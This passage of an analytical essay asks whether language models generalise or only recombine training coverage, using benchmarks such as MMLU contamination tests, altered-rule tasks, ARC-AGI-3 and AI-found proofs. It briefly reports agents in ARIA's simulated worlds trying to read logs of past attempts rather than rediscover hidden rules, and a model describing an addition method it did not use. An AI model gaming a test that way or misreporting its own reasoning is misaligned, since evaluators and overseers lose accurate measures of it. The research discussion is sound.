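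A more recent analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), also found a large common factor. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the second factor because they were strong at agentic tasks but comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. This looks like the result of one company's priorities, which suggests that training choices visibly affect the scores. But Cunningham could still attribute the common factor to priorities that all the companies share.

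Huang and colleagues found, using invented tasks, that larger models learn rarer tasks from the same text. Scores could therefore also rise together because larger models have room for more separate skills, even with no transfer and no change in the data.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a series of models of the same size with one field, such as accounting, removed from all their data. They would then give the models more and more training in other fields and test them on accounting. If the accounting scores rose along with the others, the models would be gaining something general. If they stayed flat, the correlation we see across existing models would probably come from shared coverage. The transfer studies are small versions of this experiment, and they suggest real gains in some neighbouring fields and little or none in others.

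Outsiders who don't control the training could test many companies' models in a field that none of them had covered. Puzzles designed to resemble nothing in the training data, such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark, are an attempt at this. Outsiders could also check when scores rose. If scores in a specialised field climbed steadily for years before anyone sold training data for it, the climb could not be explained by developers buying the same data. But checking this would require a record of what developers bought and when, which they keep secret.

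### What Claude learned before playing Pokémon

The LessWrong commenter cited Claude's progress at Pokémon as a sign of generalisation, but whether it is one depends heavily on that secret. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the game's gym leaders, the opponents who mark a player's progress. An earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

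If Anthropic never trained Claude on the game, Claude improved strikingly at something no customer pays for. Even then, pretraining certainly included descriptions of the route and the opponents, because the internet is full of Pokémon guides. The older model presumably had access to many of the same guides, so they don't explain the improvement well, though they may have been necessary for it. Anthropic could also have trained the newer model on other games, or on ordinary computer work that requires reading a screen, keeping notes and continuing after a mistake.

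Someone who believes in general ability would count progress after such office training as transfer. A defender of the lookup-table theory could reply that finding a door on a screen is similar enough to finding a button that the training had already covered the relevant step. They could accept the same scores and still disagree about whether the skill was new, because neither knows what Anthropic used in training and they have not agreed beforehand on what counts as similar. Scores are also comparable only if each model has the same supporting software, since a program that stores notes or helps with navigation does part of the player's work.

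A better test would be a game written after the models' training had ended, with an unfamiliar map and different rules. Researchers could give it to several generations of Claude with identical software and see whether each still got further than the last. That would rule out guides and direct practice as explanations for any improvement, although the newer models might have had more practice at games in general.

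## Signs that a model has inferred a rule

Suppose the model trained on the bankers' spreadsheets correctly handles a mine that sells next year's ore in advance. It may have learned that revenue is counted on delivery, or its training data may have included a similar mine. Kripke's quus example shows that any set of correct answers fits more than one rule, so no single test can prove that the model inferred the right one. But several kinds of behaviour make it more likely that it did.

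| Sign | Example | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers far from the examples | The model handles the mine correctly. | The pretraining text described a similar mine. |
| The right changes when a premise changes | Told that a country taxes payments when they arrive, the model changes the tax but leaves the revenue alone. | The training data also covered such countries. |
| Use of the rule for a new purpose | The model works backwards from the accounts to estimate how early customers pay. | The model also trained on auditors' work. |
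| Stating the rule and acting on it | The model explains the rule and follows it in the spreadsheet. | The explanation came from a textbook and the spreadsheet from imitating bankers. |
| Choosing informative experiments | The model asks for the one contract that would decide between two explanations. | Accountants routinely ask for that contract. |

Several of these signs together are stronger evidence that a model has inferred a rule than a single sign seen many times. The transformer that predicted orbits was accurate on millions of positions in unfamiliar solar systems, but it failed when researchers asked it to predict forces.

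### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, which means that the training data contains test problems or close copies of them, can produce the first sign in a model that has not inferred a rule. A question may look new to the tester even though the model has trained on it many times. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because people copy their questions into websites and lecture notes, which developers then collect as training text.

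Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and used three methods:

1. They searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8%, the results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer.
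2. They had 100 other questions reworded to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.
3. They hid one of the wrong answers to each of the 513 questions, told the model which answer was correct, and asked for the exact wording of the hidden one. On average, the models reproduced it 14.2% of the time.

Someone who knows the subject but has never seen the question would rarely guess the exact wording of a wrong answer, so the third result is fairly good evidence of memorisation. Some wrong answers are easy to guess, however. For example, if the other options are 2, 4 and 8, the hidden one may well be 6.

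Reddy M and Karmakar also report that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. This figure is much less convincing because it includes every question in which a model filled in one missing word correctly, which people can often do from context. The same test on newly written questions would show how often models succeed without having seen the question.

GPT-4o wrote the indirect versions for the rewording test and was the only model that did no worse on them, so some of the new questions may have been less clear to the other models. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, when random guesses would get about 25%, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added about four percentage points to the models' scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated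 questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the gain directly.

A benchmark can also be public without giving models much of an advantage. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight programming models on 19 benchmarks. They made a series of small changes to each problem that a person would ignore, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next, because memorised answers should fail abruptly. When they gradually corrupted a Shakespeare poem, GPT-4o suddenly became much worse at completing it, whereas its performance on a recent BBC article declined slowly.

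The models were not very sensitive to changes in Defects4J or CVEFixes, two of the benchmarks, which researchers had often suspected were contaminated. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from this data instead of memorising it. But low sensitivity doesn't establish this, because a model that does equally badly on the original and the changed problem also has low sensitivity.

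Testers can avoid copied answers by generating new problems. *BeyondBench* (2025) draws its puzzles from a space of more than 10¹⁵, far too many for anyone to publish. When GPT-5 could search the web, its accuracy improved by no more than 0.4%, so the answers were evidently not online. But the puzzles were of familiar kinds, including Sudoku, which thousands of websites explain how to solve. New puzzles of a familiar kind fairly test premise 3 in the argument for coverage, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a model can solve unfamiliar kinds.

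### Arithmetic in base 9

Testers can also change the rules of a familiar task. In base 9, for example, we carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 = 100. The right-hand column makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine. Someone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the procedure, but someone who has memorised ordinary sums has to memorise new ones.

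The choice of sums matters because a model that still added in base 10 would get some base-9 sums right. If we pick two-digit sums in base 9 at random, about 24% have the same answer as in base 10, since neither column adds up to nine or more.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four models on 11 tasks, both in their usual form and with altered rules. They also asked a simple question about each altered rule to check that the model had understood it. For base 9, for example, they asked for the number after a given one. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

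| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 10 or base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Working out what a Python program does, with lists counted from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Logical deduction, from premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

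In the chess task, GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares for the swapped pieces. But it was barely better than chance at judging which openings were legal (half of them were).

GPT-4 did better on sums in base 8 (60%) and base 16 (74%), which programmers often use, than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. Its accuracy evidently depended on how common the task was. But it hadn't merely memorised sums in base 10, because its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can reason and recite at the same time, in proportions that vary with the task.

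The altered tasks may simply be harder. Most people would also be slower in base 9, and might make mistakes if rushed. Wu and colleagues expect that people could do the altered tasks with enough time, but they did not test this. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Its successors usually work through a problem at length before answering, so they have more chance to follow an unfamiliar procedure step by step.

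### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested newer models by keeping the rules of chess the same and making the positions less familiar. It used 500 positions of each of three types: openings that had occurred at least a thousand times in a database of master games, positions reached after each side had made ten random moves, and positions with the pieces placed at random. The table shows how often the models proposed an illegal move.

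| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

A bishop moves the same way wherever it stands, so a model that reliably applied the rules should have done about equally well on all three types. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a position when the pieces are placed at random, but we would still expect them to know how a bishop moves.

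However, the models in the table used their lowest reasoning settings. They received each position as a line of letters and numbers and had to work out where every piece was and whether anything blocked its path. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it used a moderate amount of written reasoning. On the random boards, the average damage from its moves fell by 65%, counting each illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. It wrote about 17,000 tokens for each random board, five times as many as for an opening.

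With more reasoning, GPT-5 improved a great deal on random boards and became nearly perfect in openings. Because its opening errors nearly disappeared, the ratio of its errors on random boards to those in openings rose from about 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues stress this increase and take it as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. I think instead that GPT-5 could use the rules when it worked through a position, but that its quick answers depended much more on how familiar the position was.

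Familiarity can also make a model misreport what is in a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models had to count the pieces in altered starting positions from chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess). The models that reasoned before answering were right more than 26% of the time, and the others less than 10%. Even the better models often missed changes to a familiar board.

Changing a premise about the real world is harder to test, because one change has many consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models open-ended questions about such changes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect, mainly because the models had trouble following an effect through several interacting mechanisms. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable. The coverage thesis would predict roughly this result, but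 so would the hypothesis that the models had learned scientific rules and had no comparable rules for society.

Some chess puzzles use the ordinary rules for a new purpose, to work out what happened earlier in a game instead of choosing the next move. For example, a pawn moves straight ahead and changes column only when it captures something. If White has two pawns in the same column, at least one of them must have made a capture. If Black still has all sixteen pieces, the position can't have arisen in a real game.

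*RetroChessBench* (2026) tests models on such puzzles. On five of the tasks that required constructing a possible game, the model failed all four attempts. The researchers chose tasks partly because models failed them, so we can't infer how often models fail in general. Still, reconstructing a game requires knowing how the pieces move, as every player does, and there are far fewer examples of it than of ordinary play. More tests like this, with puzzles chosen in advance, would help show whether a model knows a rule or has only practised its usual application.

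### Invented languages

Number bases and chess variants are still close to things people write about. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) instead used invented languages that almost certainly appeared nowhere in the training text. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that only recombines common sequences of words. The prompts described the rules of each language but gave no examples of correct output, so the models had nothing to imitate. The paper tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 responses from each for every task.

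In one task, the models had to write a story in a language made of letter pairs that are extremely rare in English. Because a model might simply repeat pairs it had seen in the prompt, the team also gave the models the same list and asked for an ordinary English story. Pairs from the list made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story when it was asked to use the new language, but only 0.2% when it was asked for English. Llama-3, which had only been pretrained, showed no reliable difference between the two.

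Another task was to add an irrelevant verb, ending in *-qw*, to every verb in a text. At first the models tended to add verbs with related meanings, as one would expect from their training on ordinary language. When the instructions stressed that the added verb should have nothing to do with the sentence, the models chose less related ones.

The hardest tasks involved translation between two invented systems. The endings for verbs, for example, were as follows.

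| Tense | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | *-qw* | *-jx* |
| Present | *-jx* | *-kz* |
| Future | *-kz* | *-qw* |

A model that copied *-qw* from the first system would turn the past tense into the future tense. The task combined about 15 rules for words, endings, word order and family relationships. All the models produced translations that were closer to the correct one than random strings were, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes got it exactly right.

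A second version replaced letters with digits and punctuation marks. The median similarity to the correct translation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3. Written reasoning seems to have helped here too, although GPT-4o and Qwen3 differ in many other ways.

To check whether the models could have copied the answers, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated documents. They also tested whether continuing parts of the prompts with the words that usually follow them in those collections would lead to a correct answer, and it almost never did. The collections include OLMo-2's training text but not GPT-4o's, which is secret, so the check is more direct for OLMo-2, one of the weaker models.

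Zimmerman and colleagues make a good case that models can follow a rule when familiar word patterns favor a different answer. They don't test whether a model can *infer* a rule, because the prompt states every rule. The internet contains many ciphers and grammar exercises, so a supporter of the lookup-table theory could argue that training had covered each step of the translation. That supporter would still have to explain how Qwen3 combined about 15 steps correctly.

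### From coloured grids to unknown games

The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a solver can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to another grid. In one public puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background. In the second grids, every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in their border have stayed black. Most people notice this rule quickly without having been taught it.

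According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved them all. In the second set, ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. To limit contamination, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports the leading scores only on puzzles it has not published.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games and gives no instructions. A player sees a grid and has to discover what the available actions do and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. To set a human standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. An AI's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so an AI that tries actions at random scores badly even if it eventually wins.

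The best score on ARC-AGI-3 has risen quickly. When the benchmark was released in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, according to the corrected version of ARC Prize's paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July that the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the moves and some brief notes. When the record grows beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deletes the oldest part. A model may therefore work out what a button does, fail to note it, and have to work it out again.

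OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a harness that kept this reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. In the other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

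TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. However, the 99.9% may tell us more about whether Astra can discover rules. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and if a model can't, its score also depends on how well it copes without that memory.

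### What the games show

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its existing knowledge and experience. On this view, a system that becomes good at a game after a million rounds is less intelligent than one that becomes equally good after ten. This is why ARC Prize counts actions.

By that measure, Astra did better than the median human player. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, says that Astra has effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

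In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the effects of each control and its plans in a compact notation it had made up for the game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze, added the rules for combat and the movement of patrols, and built a tool to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra thus showed several of the signs together, since it stated a rule, acted on it and checked it against new observations.

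ARC Prize interprets the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that Astra has the breadth of human ability. The games are small, and they are much more predictable than a company's customers because their rules never change and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

A more serious objection is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. A developer could study the 25 ARC Prize games that anyone can play online, then write a program that generates thousands more, with an automatic grader and as many attempts as the model needs. Models may also have been familiar with the earlier puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' standard colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave it only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

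Earlier practice on similar games matters for Chollet's definition, because ARC Prize starts counting only when the game begins. If Astra had already played millions of similar games, it would have used far more experience than any of the human players, and its efficiency within a game would result from very inefficient training.

Even after a million practice games, Astra would still have had to infer the rules of each new one during play, so such practice matters less for the coverage thesis than we might think. The training would have covered a *method* for finding rules, such as trying one control at a time and noting the result. If that method works only on small grid games, developers would still need to cover each type of work separately. If it also works on unfamiliar software or business records, they could cover the skill of finding rules once instead of covering each rule, as the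 escape-velocity argument predicts.

A test with a different format gives some reason for doubt. In *BabyTheorist* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to infer how a grid changes from a few examples, without tools or training on the benchmark. It gave exactly the right grid in 51 to 64% of the easiest tasks, depending on the version of the test, which was below the 80% needed to pass. In one version, it solved 68% of ordinary tasks but only 32% of those that involved relations between objects, such as lining them up or swapping their colours. This comparison included only 100 tasks. Sol is also weaker than Astra, so these results don't show whether Astra's success carries over to this format.

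### Finding laws by experiment

A player can learn the rules of a small game by trying every control in turn, but scientists have to choose among far more experiments than they could perform. In a 1960 study, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but many people suspected that each number had to be two more than the last, so they tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Wason told them that these sets fitted the rule, and they became more confident in their wrong guess.

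If these two rules are equally likely, testing 8, 10, 12 gives no information, since both predict a yes. Testing 1, 2, 3 gives one bit, because only the broader rule allows it. A model that chooses 1, 2, 3 must in some sense be comparing the predictions of different rules, which it doesn't need to do to continue a familiar pattern.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can infer rules, using 324 problems from 12 areas of physics. The researchers changed the known laws, so a model that merely recalled a textbook would get them wrong. The model chooses the conditions for simulated experiments, receives the measurements, and proposes a formula.

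Suppose that the force between two masses follows

*F* = *km*₁*m*₂/*r*ⁿ

and that *n* is no longer 2. A good experimenter keeps the masses constant and doubles the distance. If the force at the first distance is 2.83 times the force at the second, then

*n* = log₂ 2.83 ≈ 1.5

An experimenter who changed a mass and the distance together could not tell how much of the difference was due to the distance. In a noisy experiment, a single pair of measurements wouldn't be enough either, because a 10% error in the ratio changes *n* by about 0.14.

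The best models of 2025 could discover some of these altered laws, but they did much worse when the system was complicated or the measurements were noisy. Access to a programming tool sometimes made the stronger models less successful, because they used it to fit a formula to the data they already had and stopped exploring too soon. Kirgis's research agents had a similar weakness. These failures suggest that deciding when the evidence is sufficient is a separate skill from knowing physics, which developers might be able to train with many simulated laws.

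### Rules that a model can put into words

In all these tests, the evidence for the rule is in the prompt or the session. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues instead tested whether a model can state a rule it learned during training from scattered examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, which they identified by a number. Each example contained only one distance, which places the unnamed city somewhere on a large circle, but the distances from three well-placed cities are enough to locate it.

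When the researchers then asked about the numbered city, the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The training examples contained none of these facts, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, the team trained models on input-output pairs from an unknown function. The models could sometimes write the function as a line of code and calculate its inverse, which is a new use of the rule.

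The results were unreliable, especially for the smaller model and for more complicated rules. The task was also easier than forming a new idea, because the models had already learned the hidden facts in another form. GPT-4 had learned about Paris in pretraining, and most of the functions were simple ones such as adding a constant, so it had to identify which known city or function fitted the examples.

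Betley and colleagues extended this to a model's own behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which it always took the riskier option. The examples never mentioned risk as a trait, but the model afterwards described itself as inclined to take risks, so it had formed a general description of itself from particular choices.

Models may also have trouble stating a rule when all the examples are in front of them. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) used games with hidden rules, including a form of chess with invented pieces. The model had to infer and describe how each piece moves, and GPT-4o judged whether the description matched the actual rule. Written reasoning sometimes made models worse at this. A wrong guess early in the reasoning can lead the model to interpret later examples to fit that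 guess, much as Wason's participants did.

Asking a model to state the rule in words can reveal an error that its score doesn't show. Suppose a model has to learn from examples that an invented piece moves two squares diagonally, and in every test position other pieces block longer moves. If the model concludes that the piece can move any distance diagonally, it might still choose only legal moves, but its description would be wrong. A model can also describe a method it didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described the school method of addition after using a different one. Testers therefore also have to check that the model's answers follow its description.

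## New discoveries as evidence

A model can't have copied a result that nobody had found when its training ended. In February 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a test of intelligence that relies on this. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects after 2030.

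General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which masses curve space and time. The transformer that predicted orbits failed to find even Newton's law. A system in Hassabis's test would have to replace that law with general relativity, even though Newton's law fitted nearly every measurement made by 1911.

Hardly any person could have passed this test either. According to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that it defines superintelligence rather than AGI. *El test de Einstein* (2026), a column in El País, asks what place would be left for the rest of us if a machine passed. Because AI can match nearly every human expert without equalling Einstein, a failure would provide little evidence about the coverage thesis. Success would be much stronger evidence, since no training example could have contained the theory.

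### Keeping the answer out

Hassabis's test requires a newly trained model. Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1911 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

Disguising the problem doesn't reliably work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the usual names, but in only 48%, no better than chance, when the researchers renamed everything. It still got relativity right every time, because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

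The names seem to have done more than prompt the model to recall history. They also raised accuracy from 25% to 83% on the two episodes, out of five, that the researchers had invented.

Training a new model on old text removes the answer in principle, but some later knowledge still gets in. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. The team filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an early version still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version contains some details of the Second World War. Later text can get in when a catalogue misdates a book or an editor adds an introduction to a later edition. The best modern programs for transcribing scanned pages also tend to insert modern facts, so the team used older ones that make more mistakes.

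*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can correctly answer questions about an event after its cutoff, something has leaked. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have learned about the event from a modern account.

A cutoff is also less sharp than its date suggests, because people keep writing about events for decades afterward. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. Accounts of events become harder for it to predict even before that year, because the court chronicles that make up most of its material on the period stop at 1820. A physics model with a cutoff of 1911 would similarly be trained on little text about the newest ideas of its time.

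Some of those ideas were Einstein's own. He published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he realized that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and he concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same effects locally. He described this equivalence principle in a review article soon afterwards and again in 1911. A complete archive up to 1911 would therefore include the central idea of general relativity, and the system would only have to work out the rest, which took Einstein another four years. To test whether AI could think of the central idea itself, researchers would have to use only data up to about 1906.

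The person who writes the prompt can also give away part of the answer by choosing which evidence to show. Suppose physicists knew of 1,000 puzzling measurements, and three of them pointed to the new theory. There are about 166 million ways to choose three measurements from 1,000, so a prompt that shows only those three supplies about 27 bits of information (log₂ 166,000,000) that scientists at the time had to find for themselves.

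Researchers can test AI in invented worlds instead of on past discoveries. The British research agency ARIA (2026) tests AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, agents that could see logs of previous attempts sometimes tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. His model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes further training on physics texts, followed by reinforcement learning in which the model had to reason about why certain observations contradict nineteenth-century physics. One of these is the photoelectric effect. Dim blue light can knock electrons out of some metals even when bright red light can't, which makes no sense if light is only a wave.

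One version of Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, scored 0.58 on his own physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But explaining a contradiction that someone else has pointed out is only part of a discovery, and Hla chose observations that he knew had led to quantum theory. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, which summarises an article by Igor Berecki, reports that the project did not independently discover relativity or quantum physics.

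Levine's model, talkie, is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team wants to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. One of its more modest tests so far measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

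In another test, models trained only on pre-1931 text had to write programs in Python, a programming language from 1991. They received a few example programs in the prompt and had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For example, when the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, the model talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

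Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. I would give it less weight because the model had 100 attempts. A model that made this change only 1% of the time would still have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once.

The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language and numeracy. Poor transcription probably explains some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

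These models are too weak for us to learn much from their failures. Developers need about 20 tokens of text per parameter, by a common rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison applied to another historical model. Hla's 22 billion tokens would therefore support a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and talkie's 260 billion would support one with 13 billion. A modern model trained on 30 trillion tokens learns from more than 100 times as much text as talkie.

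Levine's team thinks it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But the original ChatGPT had modern physics textbooks to learn from and still made mistakes in school mathematics. If a similarly capable model failed to come up with general relativity, we couldn't tell whether it was unable to form the idea or just unable to do the algebra.

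### Open problems in mathematics

Researchers can test the strongest models on unsolved mathematical problems without removing anything from the training data, because nobody has written the solutions yet. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), AI systems at Google DeepMind solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. The systems combined language models with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

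On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize.

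On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others, and that a company representative said it had released about half of the results without full verification.

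Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but that may partly be because so few of them had been read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified in Lean. The model also attempted thousands of questions, and the 372 problems are the ones it solved, so we can't infer from them how it would do on a problem that mathematicians had chosen in advance.

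The Riemann hypothesis is such a problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

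The verifiers also had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement, because a computer will also accept a valid proof of an easier one. They found that his version was identical to the definition already in the library, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

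Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks. Alpöge directed the search but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he does not yet understand all the arguments.

### Known techniques in a new order

A lookup table of solved problems could not have produced these proofs. But the models may have found them without inferring anything new about mathematics, roughly as follows:

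1. The training text contains a large stock of techniques, each used in many published proofs.
2. The model splits an open problem into smaller steps and tries familiar techniques on each one.
3. A checker such as Lean rejects the invalid steps, and the model tries again.
4. After enough attempts, some sequence of familiar techniques leads to a proof.

Several details fit this account. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress he and Alpöge had made with an approach started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Human mathematicians had evidently found a promising approach to the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search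 from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Search can't contribute as much as this account implies. Suppose there are 1,000 techniques and a proof needs ten of them in the right order. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. If the model can narrow the choice to five techniques at each step, only about ten million sequences remain. Lean doesn't help narrow the choice, because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof. The model must therefore be very good at judging which technique suits which problem. It may do this by matching the problem to similar ones or by using some general understanding of why the techniques work, and we can't tell which from the finished proof.

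The opposite view is that mathematicians also combine known techniques, so calling a proof a recombination doesn't distinguish a model from a mathematician. On this view, if recombination doesn't count as discovery, most human discoveries don't count either. Even Einstein didn't invent the mathematics of general relativity. He asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help, and Grossmann found what Einstein needed in Riemann's nineteenth-century work on curvature.

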